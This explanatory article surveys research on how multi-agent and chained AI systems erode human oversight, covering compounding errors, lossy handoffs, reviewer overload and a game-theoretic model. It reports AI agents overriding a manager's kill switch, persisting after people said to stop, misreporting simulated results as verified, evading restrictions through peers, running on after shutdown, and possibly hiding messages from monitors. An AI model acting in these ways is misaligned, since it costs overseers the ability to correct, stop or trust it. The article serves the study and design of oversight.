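# Multi-agent and chained AI systems and the loss of human oversight

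## What these systems are and what overseeing them requires

A multi-agent or chained AI system consists of several components that pass work to one another. Each component is an AI model or an agent built around one. In a chained system, the output of one component becomes the input of the next. Most components are large language models, programs that have learned to predict the next word from large amounts of text and can therefore follow written instructions on almost any subject. Human oversight of such a system means that people can see what it is doing, understand it well enough to judge it, and change or stop it in time.

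Suppose a company sets up three components to handle supplier contracts. The first reads a forty-page contract and writes a one-page summary, the second uses the summary to draw up a payment schedule, and the third sends the money according to the schedule. Suppose also that the summary leaves out a clause that makes the final payment due only after an inspection. The second component never receives the contract, so its schedule accurately reflects an incomplete summary, and the third follows that schedule exactly. An employee who compares the payments with the schedule will find no discrepancy. To catch the mistake, the employee would have to go back to the contract, which is the work the company built the chain to save.

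### Agents, handoffs and shared files

None of the three components in that chain needs to be an agent. *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses the steps as it goes. An agent is an AI model run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through software tools such as a web search or an email account, observes the outcome, and repeats the process. "Plans" here means only that the model writes text that would count as a plan if a person had written it. Each pass through the loop depends on the result of the previous one, so nobody can list the steps beforehand.

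Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they exchange messages, delegate tasks or act in a shared environment, because one agent's actions can then depend on another's.

A handoff is the point where one component passes information or a task to another, and its format matters a good deal. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks an office chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, without mentioning the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class fare from the wrong city. If the chatbot had filled in a form with a field for each item, the empty fields would have stopped the booking.

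Agents also affect one another through the information they store. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so builders give agents files and memory stores for keeping plans and results. Other agents may later find those files and rely on them. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 model invented a 93-person contact list while helping to organise an event. When o3 told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found it treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list. People repeatedly told them it didn't exist, but they kept searching until someone stepped in to stop them.

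### Why builders divide the work

Despite such trouble, using several agents can be worthwhile because they can specialise, work in parallel and finish sooner, though a single capable agent is better for some tasks. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a research question among sub-agents, each with its own context window, instructions and line of search. On the company's internal test, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running the same model as the lead agent. Running three to five sub-agents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

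The multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of web browsing, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from doing more work rather than from anything special about cooperation. Anthropic also found that most coding tasks were harder to divide among agents than research, since the parts depend on one another. These figures are for 2025 models, but people still build such systems because they can use more computation to cover more in less time.

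Some multi-agent systems arise without anyone considering that trade-off. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that departments tend to automate separately. A personnel agent that processes a new employee then has to interact with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay.

### Four arrangements, and where a person can stand

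A fixed pipeline, like the contract chain, is the easiest arrangement to supervise because its components always run in the same order. The builder knows where every handoff will occur and can put an automatic check or a person there. In Anthropic's example, one component writes an outline, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and another component writes the document. In the contract chain, the useful place for a person is between the summary and the schedule, with access to the contract. A person who only approves payments at the end is least able to spot earlier mistakes.

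An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents and assembles their results. It decides during the run how many sub-agents to start and what to tell them, so the handoffs are not known in advance. A person can approve the orchestrator's plan at the beginning and read its answer at the end, but intervening in between is harder. In Anthropic's 2025 design, the lead agent waited for each batch of sub-agents to finish and could not steer them while they worked, so a person giving instructions through the lead agent could not either. The sub-agents condense their results and the orchestrator condenses them again, so the person reads a summary of summaries. The orchestrator's mistakes also spread to the sub-agents. As Reid and colleagues noted in 2025, sub-agents generally cannot see the whole task, so they are badly placed to notice that the orchestrator has divided it wrongly.

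Peers in a shared environment have no orchestrator. They may be working together on one problem, such as diagnosing a breakdown from several angles, or they may each have a lasting job of their own and interact over shared resources. A large group of agents that work in parallel and can communicate is called a swarm. The group's activity need not pass through any single point, so there is no obvious place for an overseer to monitor it. People can still oversee the environment by watching the shared channel and file store, capping the number of agents, withdrawing access to a tool, or switching the whole system off. These controls are crude, and using them well requires knowing what the group is doing. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026), who co-wrote a book on AI agents, doubts that anyone can know this for long. Davenport puts the limit at perhaps fewer than ten agents, and contrasts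 it with a swarm of roughly 10,000 that OpenAI set to work on a mathematical problem. That limit is an opinion, not a measurement, and it concerns following everything each agent does, which is only one way to oversee a group.

In the last arrangement, separately owned AI systems meet through their outputs, as when a customer's agent negotiates with a shop's agent. Each owner can have a person oversee its own side of the exchange, with a record of that side, but no one has authority over both. This is why Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. Sometimes the link is a user who copies one chatbot's answer into another to get a second opinion. The user handles every transfer but may not realise that there is a chain to oversee. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* (2026), an article by Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that such transfers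 strip out context and doubt, and that the second opinion is less independent than it looks because the models rely on similar data. Marwala offers no measurements to support these claims.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The main exception was coding tools that start their own sub-agents. Many businesses had several agents but had not connected them on purpose, though the agents could still interact through a shared document or calendar.

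### Seeing, understanding, authority and time

Oversight requires more than having a person somewhere in the process. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers are effective when they have the power to affect the system or its results, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that suit the role.

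For chained systems, it helps to divide the knowledge that oversight requires into seeing what happens and understanding it, and the power it requires into the authority to intervene and the time to do so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws on control theory to reach a similar division, describing control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Such a loop can fail because the sensor is broken or because the intervention comes too late.

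A system can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, complete logs let a reviewer see every action, but the reasons for a decision may be scattered across the contexts of many agents. Reid and colleagues call this oversight illegibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises a related problem for liability, which is that it may be hard to identify when and how a failure occurred when several agents are involved.

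An overseer may also understand the problem and be unable to do anything about it. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on the overseer's objections. The people watching the AI Village agents knew that the contact list did not exist, but saying so changed nothing, and it took a different kind of intervention to end the search. Some evidence suggests that lacking authority also affects an overseer's grasp of events. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and less causally connected to the crash that followed. These self-reports do not show that the participants knew less, but they suggest that a nominal overseer may stop regarding the outcome as theirs to prevent.

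Overseers also need enough time to act. A working stop button and a clear view don't help if the money has gone before the alert appears. When agents produce more activity than reviewers can examine properly, the result is oversight saturation. How much time an overseer needs depends on the job, and Gaube and colleagues separate layers of oversight that run at different speeds. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient has to act before anyone treats that patient, while a designer who watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy can work over weeks from combined data. The slower kind scales much better to large numbers of agents, but it prevents later harm rather than harm already under way.

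Two common terms describe how a person oversees a system in real time. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system run and can step in. Being on the loop depends heavily on noticing trouble early, because the system isn't guaranteed to pause for a decision. Neither term implies that the person understands what they are overseeing. For example, the employee who approves payments at the end of the contract chain is fully in the loop but still approves the wrong payment.

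Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. Sterz and colleagues cite an older description of it as using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They also point to studies in which operators caught the machine's errors, and to others in which people trusted the machine too little and overrode correct outputs. But a chain encourages the bias, because the output that reaches the reviewer is fluent, consistent with the previous step, and apparently already checked by other components.

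### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about these systems make at least three claims, often together: that oversight becomes harder, that people lose oversight in practice, and that the system pursues goals of its own. The claims differ in strength, and someone could accept the first and reject the other two.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes between "passive" and "active" loss of control. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. In active loss, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control gradually and without any AI gaining it. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* sets a much higher threshold, defining loss of control as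 AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. If the doctors in a hospital department stop reading the scans, the department has lost oversight in practice but is far from meeting that definition.

Much confusion comes from treating evidence about whether AI systems resist control as evidence about whether people still exercise it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The label grades the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, and the review covers models only up to mid-2025. The review also excluded passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising control, so its finding is no reassurance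 about that risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise reports growing evidence of control-undermining capabilities, still insufficient for loss of control in the drastic sense, but this does not show whether overseers in ordinary workplaces are coping.

An agent that oversteps its limits does not necessarily have goals of its own. It may be persisting with a task that people set, which can also be dangerous. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) expresses the chance that an agent gets outside its approved scope on a given occasion as *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that it tries and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. If an agent tries one time in ten and the barrier fails half the time, the agent gets out one time in twenty. Repairing the barrier lowers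 that figure without changing the agent. Of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect in 20. Thirteen incidents involved agents that carried on when they should have stopped, and in six the agents could not have completed the task within their limits.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a group to have a goal. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, put this question to the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the view that collectives such as companies and states can be goal-directed agents. If that view extends to swarms, examining each member separately might not be enough to determine what the group is pursuing.

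Showing that oversight becomes harder requires an account of the mechanism and a comparison, such as the same reviewers tracing an error through one agent and through ten. Showing that people lose oversight in practice requires records of real use, including how often overseers changed an outcome and whether they could have. Showing that a system has goals of its own requires experiments that rule out the instructions, the task and leaks in the test environment as explanations. Theory, laboratory experiments with groups of agents and studies of human overseers mostly address the difficulty of oversight, though some of the experiments also test what agents will do against instructions. Records from defence, science and medicine are the best guide to what happens in practice. Incident reports bear on all three claims but are the hardest to interpret.

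## Why a chain can be harder to understand and stop than its parts

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each of ten steps in a chain goes right 97% of the time, an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and nobody corrects the errors. The chance that the whole chain goes right is 0.97^10, or about 74%. A component that looks reliable when tested alone can therefore belong to a chain that fails about one time in four. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the general rule as P(success) = (1 − *p*)^*m*, where *p* is the error rate per step and *m* is the number of steps. Even with 99% accuracy per step, a workflow of a hundred steps succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

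A checker after each step would raise the chain's success rate, assuming it repairs every error it catches and never spoils correct work. If the checker catches 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the chain succeeds about 94% of the time. If it catches only 30%, the error rate falls to 2.1%, and the chain succeeds about 81% of the time.

A checker with the same blind spots as the worker could plausibly catch as few as 30% of the worker's errors. Errors that several components tend to make together, often because they share a model or training data, are called correlated errors, and they limit how much extra checking can help. Two independent checkers that each catch 80% of errors together let only 4% through, but if both miss exactly the same errors, 20% still get through, the same as with one checker.

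The same problem affects voting. Five copies of a model may agree because they all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues describe how models trained to be agreeable can also reach false agreement by drifting towards what other agents have already said. Experiments have found that different models share errors too, so using several different models helps less than one might hope, though it is still better than using one. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family.

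### When later components build on the mistake

In the formula, an error spoils the run, but a real chain usually keeps going because the next component treats the faulty output as valid input. An error that later components accept and build on is called a cascading failure. For an overseer, it is worse than a crash because the chain still delivers a finished product. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

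*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. When a problem was flagged, the systems usually retried or made a new plan while keeping the mistaken belief. None of the responses fully removed the error.

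Anthropic's Claude annotated the runs in that study. The main check against human judgement compared Claude's answers with older labels, and they matched to within one step in 59% of cases. A bigger limitation is that the sample included only failed runs. It left out runs in which agents noticed and fixed an early mistake, so the figures show how failures unfold but not how common they are.

The formula ignores the fact that agents recover from some errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. Agents that fixed all their errors finished the task more often, but those that fixed only some finished about as often as those that fixed none.

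Leaving out recovery makes the formula too pessimistic, but other omissions make it too optimistic. It ignores how serious each error is. A misspelt name in a contract summary is usually harmless, while a missing inspection clause results in money being paid out. It also ignores that one error can make the next more likely. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, suggests that long runs fail faster than a constant error rate would predict, and offers agents' limited ability to detect and undo early mistakes as a possible reason. That can't be the whole reason, because the formula already assumes that nobody undoes mistakes. For success to fall faster than the formula predicts, the error rate has to rise during the run, for instance because earlier mistakes cause later ones.

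Direct evidence that errors compound across steps is also weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Less Is More* (2026) compared ways of using language models to answer questions about software code. With one model, an agent that used tools over several steps was right 25.0% of the time, against 58.3% for an alternative approach. The agent took 4.8 steps on average. If each step were 90% accurate, about four in ten runs would fail, but the 90% figure is an assumption. The study also did not separate compounding from other causes, such as the agent gathering more and more context without ever answering.

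*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against pessimism about long chains. It describes a system that solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi requiring over a million moves without making a mistake. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Each agent in the system works out just one move. The system asks for that move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, and it discards badly formatted answers because bad formatting often accompanies bad reasoning.

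If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, an answer that wins by a lead of *k* votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). With *p* = 0.99 and a million moves, the chance of a perfect run is effectively zero without voting, about a third with a required lead of three votes, and about 99% with a lead of four.

So errors don't inevitably accumulate, but preventing it this way requires somebody to divide the task into tiny steps beforehand. The right answer at each step must also be more likely than any wrong one, and the votes must be independent. If a model prefers the same wrong answer most of the time, voting makes that answer nearly certain. A puzzle with fixed rules meets these conditions far more easily than a contract negotiation does. Meyerson and colleagues' result also shows that a chain can be reliable without being easy to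 follow. When the final result is as easy to check as whether the disks are on the right peg, an overseer doesn't need to understand the million moves that produced it.

### What goes missing at a handoff

The supplier-contract chain lost the inspection clause because the scheduling component received only a summary. The obvious remedy is to pass the original along with the summary. Reid and colleagues found that some tightly limited customer-service systems do this, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Doing so becomes harder as the chain grows, because every component has to read everything that came before.

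Passing on the original may be impossible when different companies own the components. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied what happens to explanations in that case. Their example is a hiring tool that relies on other companies' products to read scanned documents, extract the text and predict the candidate's quality. A developer that has to explain each of the tool's decisions can't examine the other companies' models as it would its own, so it combines their explanations with an explanation of its own component.

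An explanation here is a list of numbers that estimate how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For instance, one more year of experience might raise a candidate's score by 0.2. If each company provides these numbers for its component, the developer can multiply them together, using the chain rule from calculus, to estimate how the original inputs affect the final decision. But each company estimates its numbers from a limited set of test queries, so they are all slightly off, and these errors carry over into the combined result.

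For a straight chain of *d* components, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the combined explanation is at most

*C*^(*d*−1) × *E* + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2)),

where *E* is the error in the explanation furthest upstream. *C* and *K* are constants that depend on how sensitive the components are and how noisy the estimates are. If *C* is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With *C* = 1.5 and five components, for example, the upstream error counts about five times over. The proof assumes that the components respond smoothly to small changes, and that the estimation errors average out to zero and don't depend on anything upstream. It gives a worst case, so a particular chain may do much better.

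Hopkins and colleagues also simulated branching chains of small neural networks and compared the combined explanation with the one that somebody with access to the whole chain could compute. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain grew longer and as more components fed into each step. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would have had to change more about their application to reverse the decision.

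These were toy models trained on artificial data, and most agents pass one another prose, not lists of sensitivities. The theorem is also as much about missing access as about the length of the chain. A company that owns every component can query the whole chain and explain it directly, and even an outsider could do this if it paid to query the upstream models hundreds or thousands of times. The result therefore matters most for separately owned systems, where the person who has to justify a decision can't inspect most of what produced it.

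### A full record that nobody can piece together

An organization that owns every component of a system and logs everything they do may still be unable to understand the system. Suppose a purchasing agent rejects a supplier because a shared file describes the supplier as unreliable. A second agent wrote that file after misreading a third agent's message about a late delivery from a different supplier. All three logs are complete, but a reviewer who opens the first finds a sensible decision based on a company file. To find the error, the reviewer has to work out which other logs to read and in what order.

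A group of agents becomes harder to oversee as it grows, because the number of pairs a reviewer may have to check rises quickly. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and fifty form 1,225. Most pairs may never exchange anything important, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones will.

A model's written reasoning may also mislead, because it doesn't always match the strategy the model follows. Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best sources available, but they warn that if developers reward agents for reasoning that looks good to a monitor, the agents may learn to communicate in ways the monitor misses.

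Better records can help with much of this. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching a short readable form to every handoff, mapping which agents influenced which, and giving reviewers software that searches and summarises the logs. They also propose a direct test in which reviewers try to reconstruct what happened in a finished run and why, and their answers are scored. If an AI model writes the summaries, though, the reviewer depends on another handoff.

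Even a perfect reconstruction of a failure may not reveal a single step to blame. Suppose one agent cuts a factory's stock of a spare part from ten to four because deliveries take only two days. Meanwhile, another agent sees that the factory keeps ten in stock and switches to a cheaper supplier that takes a week to deliver. The factory runs out of the part and production halts. Reversing either decision would have prevented the halt, but each was reasonable given what the agent knew. This is diffuse causation, in which a harm arises from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions and has no single decisive step.

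*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) formalizes this difficulty as an impossibility theorem about groups of people and agents. Suppose we want to hold participants responsible only for outcomes they causally affected, and only to the extent that they could have known about them. Suppose we also want to allocate all of the responsibility without giving anyone a merely token share. According to the theorem, an allocation that meets all these demands always exists while the group's combined autonomy is below a certain threshold, but none exists once it passes that threshold.

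Reid and colleagues suggest a practical response, which is to assign accountability to a named role in advance, regardless of who turns out to have caused the harm. The person in that role then has a reason to prevent problems, but they would still need to find out which part of the system to repair.

Investigators may also blame the wrong step. Wang and colleagues could compare 88 of their runs with older human labels of the decisive mistake, and in 37 of them the error had entered earlier than the label indicated. In a separate scan of 58 runs of one system, they found that a content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An agent other than the orchestrator was listed as the source of 21 of those 25 failures in the existing labels.

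### How many reviewers a group of agents needs

The number of reviewers needed to examine everything that a group of agents does is

agents × actions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60.

Fifty agents that each take 20 actions an hour produce 1,000 actions an hour. At two minutes per review, checking them all takes about 33 people working without a break. With only 30 reviewers, who can check 900 actions an hour, the backlog grows by 100 every hour. After eight hours, 800 actions are waiting, and a new one waits about 53 minutes for review. If the agents act without waiting for approval, the reviewers are by then checking actions taken almost an hour earlier.

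When reviewers have more to check than they can handle, they may spend less time on each item. This keeps the queue short, so the problem doesn't show up in the statistics. Fatigue and loss of skill can make the problem worse.

Saturation and illegibility also make each other worse, because the time per review isn't constant. If understanding one agent's action means reading what several others did, each action takes longer to review in a larger group. Suppose doubling the group to 100 agents raises the time per review from two minutes to three. The number of reviewers needed then triples, from about 33 to 100.

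Few organisations would hire 33 people to watch 50 agents. They would more likely use an AI model to select which actions people review. If it selects 5% of the agents' 1,000 actions an hour, people review 50 an hour, which takes only about 1.7 reviewers. But nobody sees the other 950, so even flawless reviewers can only catch the harmful actions that the model selects. If ten of the 1,000 actions are harmful and the model selects eight of them, two go unreviewed every hour, or 16 in an eight-hour day. If the model shares the agents' blind spots and selects only three, 56 go unreviewed in a day.

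Selection is still much better than checking a random 5%, which would catch one harmful action every two hours on average. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that manual oversight may be ineffective at scale and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. Organisations can also reduce how much needs review. Reid and colleagues suggest handling minor, reversible actions by fixed rules, having people review only irreversible or unusual ones, and slowing or pausing agents whenever the queue exceeds what the reviewers can handle. They also recommend planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, to find out how much gets past both the selector and the people.

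The formula shows that reviewing every action doesn't scale, but a person may still be able to keep control by limiting the agents' permissions and checking the results. That works best when actions are reversible and mistakes soon become visible.

### Complexity, coupling and the trouble with stopping

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives the best-known account of why well-run systems sometimes fail badly. It grew out of a study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow's theory rests on two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling when events follow one another quickly and with little slack, so operators have no time to pause and no easy substitute for a failed part.

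Each property is manageable by itself. People have time to work out what is happening in a confusing system with plenty of slack, and they can plan the right response in advance for a fast system with simple connections. When a system has both properties, trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

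The supplier-contract chain is tightly coupled but simple, because payment follows directly from the schedule and there are only two handoffs. The AI Village agents that spent four days hunting for an imaginary contact list formed a complex but loosely coupled system. Their interactions were confusing, but they mainly wasted time, so people didn't have to respond quickly. A swarm with shared files and direct access to a company's bank account would be both complex and tightly coupled.

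Critics of Perrow have pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run complex and tightly coupled operations for long periods with few serious accidents. They credit constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small mistakes. Critics have also complained that Perrow gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes the theory hard to test. It can still guide design, because builders can often loosen the coupling even when they can't remove the complexity. For example, a 24-hour hold on payments gives people a day to notice that something is wrong, even though it doesn't make a swarm easier to understand.

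Kolt and colleagues reach a similar view through complexity theory, which studies systems such as financial markets and insect colonies. They argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time. A lockdown does more good at the beginning of a pandemic, when little is known about the disease, than after it has spread. If failures among agents spread in a similar way, the problem may grow much larger while an overseer waits to understand it fully.

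Stopping a group also takes more than switching off one agent. Reid and colleagues point out that an orchestrator's sub-agents may keep running unnoticed after someone shuts the orchestrator down. The builder can prevent this by passing the shutdown signal to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit. An agent may also get around a restriction by asking another agent with broader permissions, if that agent assumes the request is authorised. Removing one agent's access to a payment system then achieves little unless the other agents check which agent the request originally came from.

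Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already done. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, so the restored system would have repeated the mistake. They also describe an agent, working in a simulated company, that had to contact a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

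### Agents that would wait alone but not together

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that the components of a system can each behave well without the whole behaving well. For example, a monitor that checks each agent separately can miss a harmful task that someone has divided into innocent-looking pieces.

Corrigibility is the willingness to accept correction or shutdown by the people in charge. The standard model of it is the off-switch game, devised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Suppose the agent estimates that an action is equally likely to gain 5 or lose 3. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting for a person who approves good actions and blocks bad ones is worth 2.5, because it removes the loss. The agent therefore waits because it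 is uncertain whether the action is good.

An agent has less reason to wait for a person's decision if the person makes mistakes. Let *μ* be the value the agent expects from acting, *σ* its uncertainty, and *β* how erratically the person chooses. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that if the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve, it is willing to wait exactly when |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*). If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the agent waits when *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking if *μ* is higher and switches itself off if *μ* is lower.

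Agrawal and colleagues then put two such agents under one manager. Each controls an advertising campaign and can launch it by overriding the manager's kill switch, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, and their combined value is 0.4 times the first's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. The table shows what each agent expects from every combination of choices, with agent 1's figure first.

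| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), and the same holds for agent 2 when agent 1 scraps. Each agent is therefore corrigible individually. But if both are waiting, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39). Once it launches, agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03), and agent 1 still does better by launching than by waiting (−0.10 instead of −0.18). Both agents override the manager, and this is the only stable outcome in which each agent settles on one option. By their own estimates, both would have been better off if both had waited.

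Agent 1 launches its own campaign because a fallible manager might otherwise run only the other one, which agent 1 expects to do badly. If the manager always chose the best option, agent 1 would not have this motive, and waiting would never be worse than launching.

The result also depends on how the two actions combine. If the value of doing both is the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible individually are always corrigible together. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for two agents and say the argument extends to any number. But this guarantee can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, and doing both actions brings a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so it no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures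 with many other ways of combining the values and conclude that such failures are the norm.

That conclusion comes from a very simple model, in which two agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and never revise their beliefs. Its definition of incorrigibility also covers an agent that scraps its campaign without asking, which is hardly a loss of control. Agents built on language models may not calculate this way at all. Even the original result for a single agent is sensitive to its assumptions. The LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that a related model stops producing corrigible agents after minor changes to the assumptions that the game happens once, the person is rational, and asking carries no penalty.

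Other models with several agents can favour deference. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models an agent defending against an adversary and finds that it typically becomes more likely to consult a person as it grows less certain which game it is playing. Communication might help too. In an earlier draft, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence systems that each score 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it scores 4 and the other scores 2. Each system does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a reliable way for each to confirm that the other is waiting would solve the problem.

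The simplest remedy is to remove the option to override. In the advertising example, an agent without the password to the advertising account cannot launch anything, whatever it expects the other agent to do. The model is most worrying where people have given agents the power to override for the sake of speed or convenience.

### From possible to likely

Under the corrigibility theorem, agents that are individually corrigible can together override their overseer, given some beliefs and some ways of combining their actions. A group is therefore not guaranteed to be safe because every member passed its tests. The other models mostly indicate the direction of an effect. In them, longer chains, more closely related checkers and busier agents make oversight harder if nothing else changes.

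Theory alone can't establish how often any of this happens. The ten-step chain succeeds 94% of the time with one checker and 81% with another, and a company can't calculate which checker it has. It has to measure how often models make the same mistakes, how often agents repair them, and how many planted errors human reviewers catch.

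## Laboratory experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes and how often agents correct them, mostly on questions with known answers. Knowing the answers lets experimenters find the exact step where a chain went wrong, but people overseeing a working system rarely have answers to check against.

### Errors in a three-step chain

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and exam subjects. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak filled these roles with GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations.

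Most wrong final answers began with the planner. Across all the combinations, the planner was wrong about 900 times in 5,384 attempts, and the finished chains were wrong about 690 times. The executor and critic added some errors but reduced the total by roughly a quarter. They cut errors from 377 to about 230 on exam questions, but only from 478 to about 435 on logic puzzles.

Barrak also compared two kinds of handoff. In a simple chain, each component passed on only the question and a one-letter answer. In an "accountable" chain, the components had defined roles, used a fixed format and left a record of each stage. The accountable chain was more accurate in 17 of 24 comparisons and slightly less accurate in five. The biggest gain was on the programming questions, where the accuracy of a chain of three Claude components rose from 61% to 98%. The type of handoff made little difference on the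 logic puzzles.

In one of the simple chains, the final check made the results worse. Gemini alone answered 99% of the programming questions correctly. When two Gemini components passed their answer to GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 72%, close to the 69% that GPT-4o scored alone. GPT-4o was evidently replacing good answers with its own. With the structured handoff, the same three components scored 98%.

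Barrak changed the roles, the format and the records together, so it is unclear which part of the structured handoff helped. The best chains performed about as well as Gemini alone, and accountable chains cost two to three times as much as single models and took far longer.

Open-ended work produces a wider range of failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven popular multi-agent systems into 14 types, based on six experts' examination of their runs. The latest version covers 1,642 recorded runs, with failure rates between 41% and 86.7% depending on the system. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an earlier version, about 42% of the failures came from how builders specified the task and the roles, 37% from breakdowns between agents, and 21% from missing or inadequate checks.

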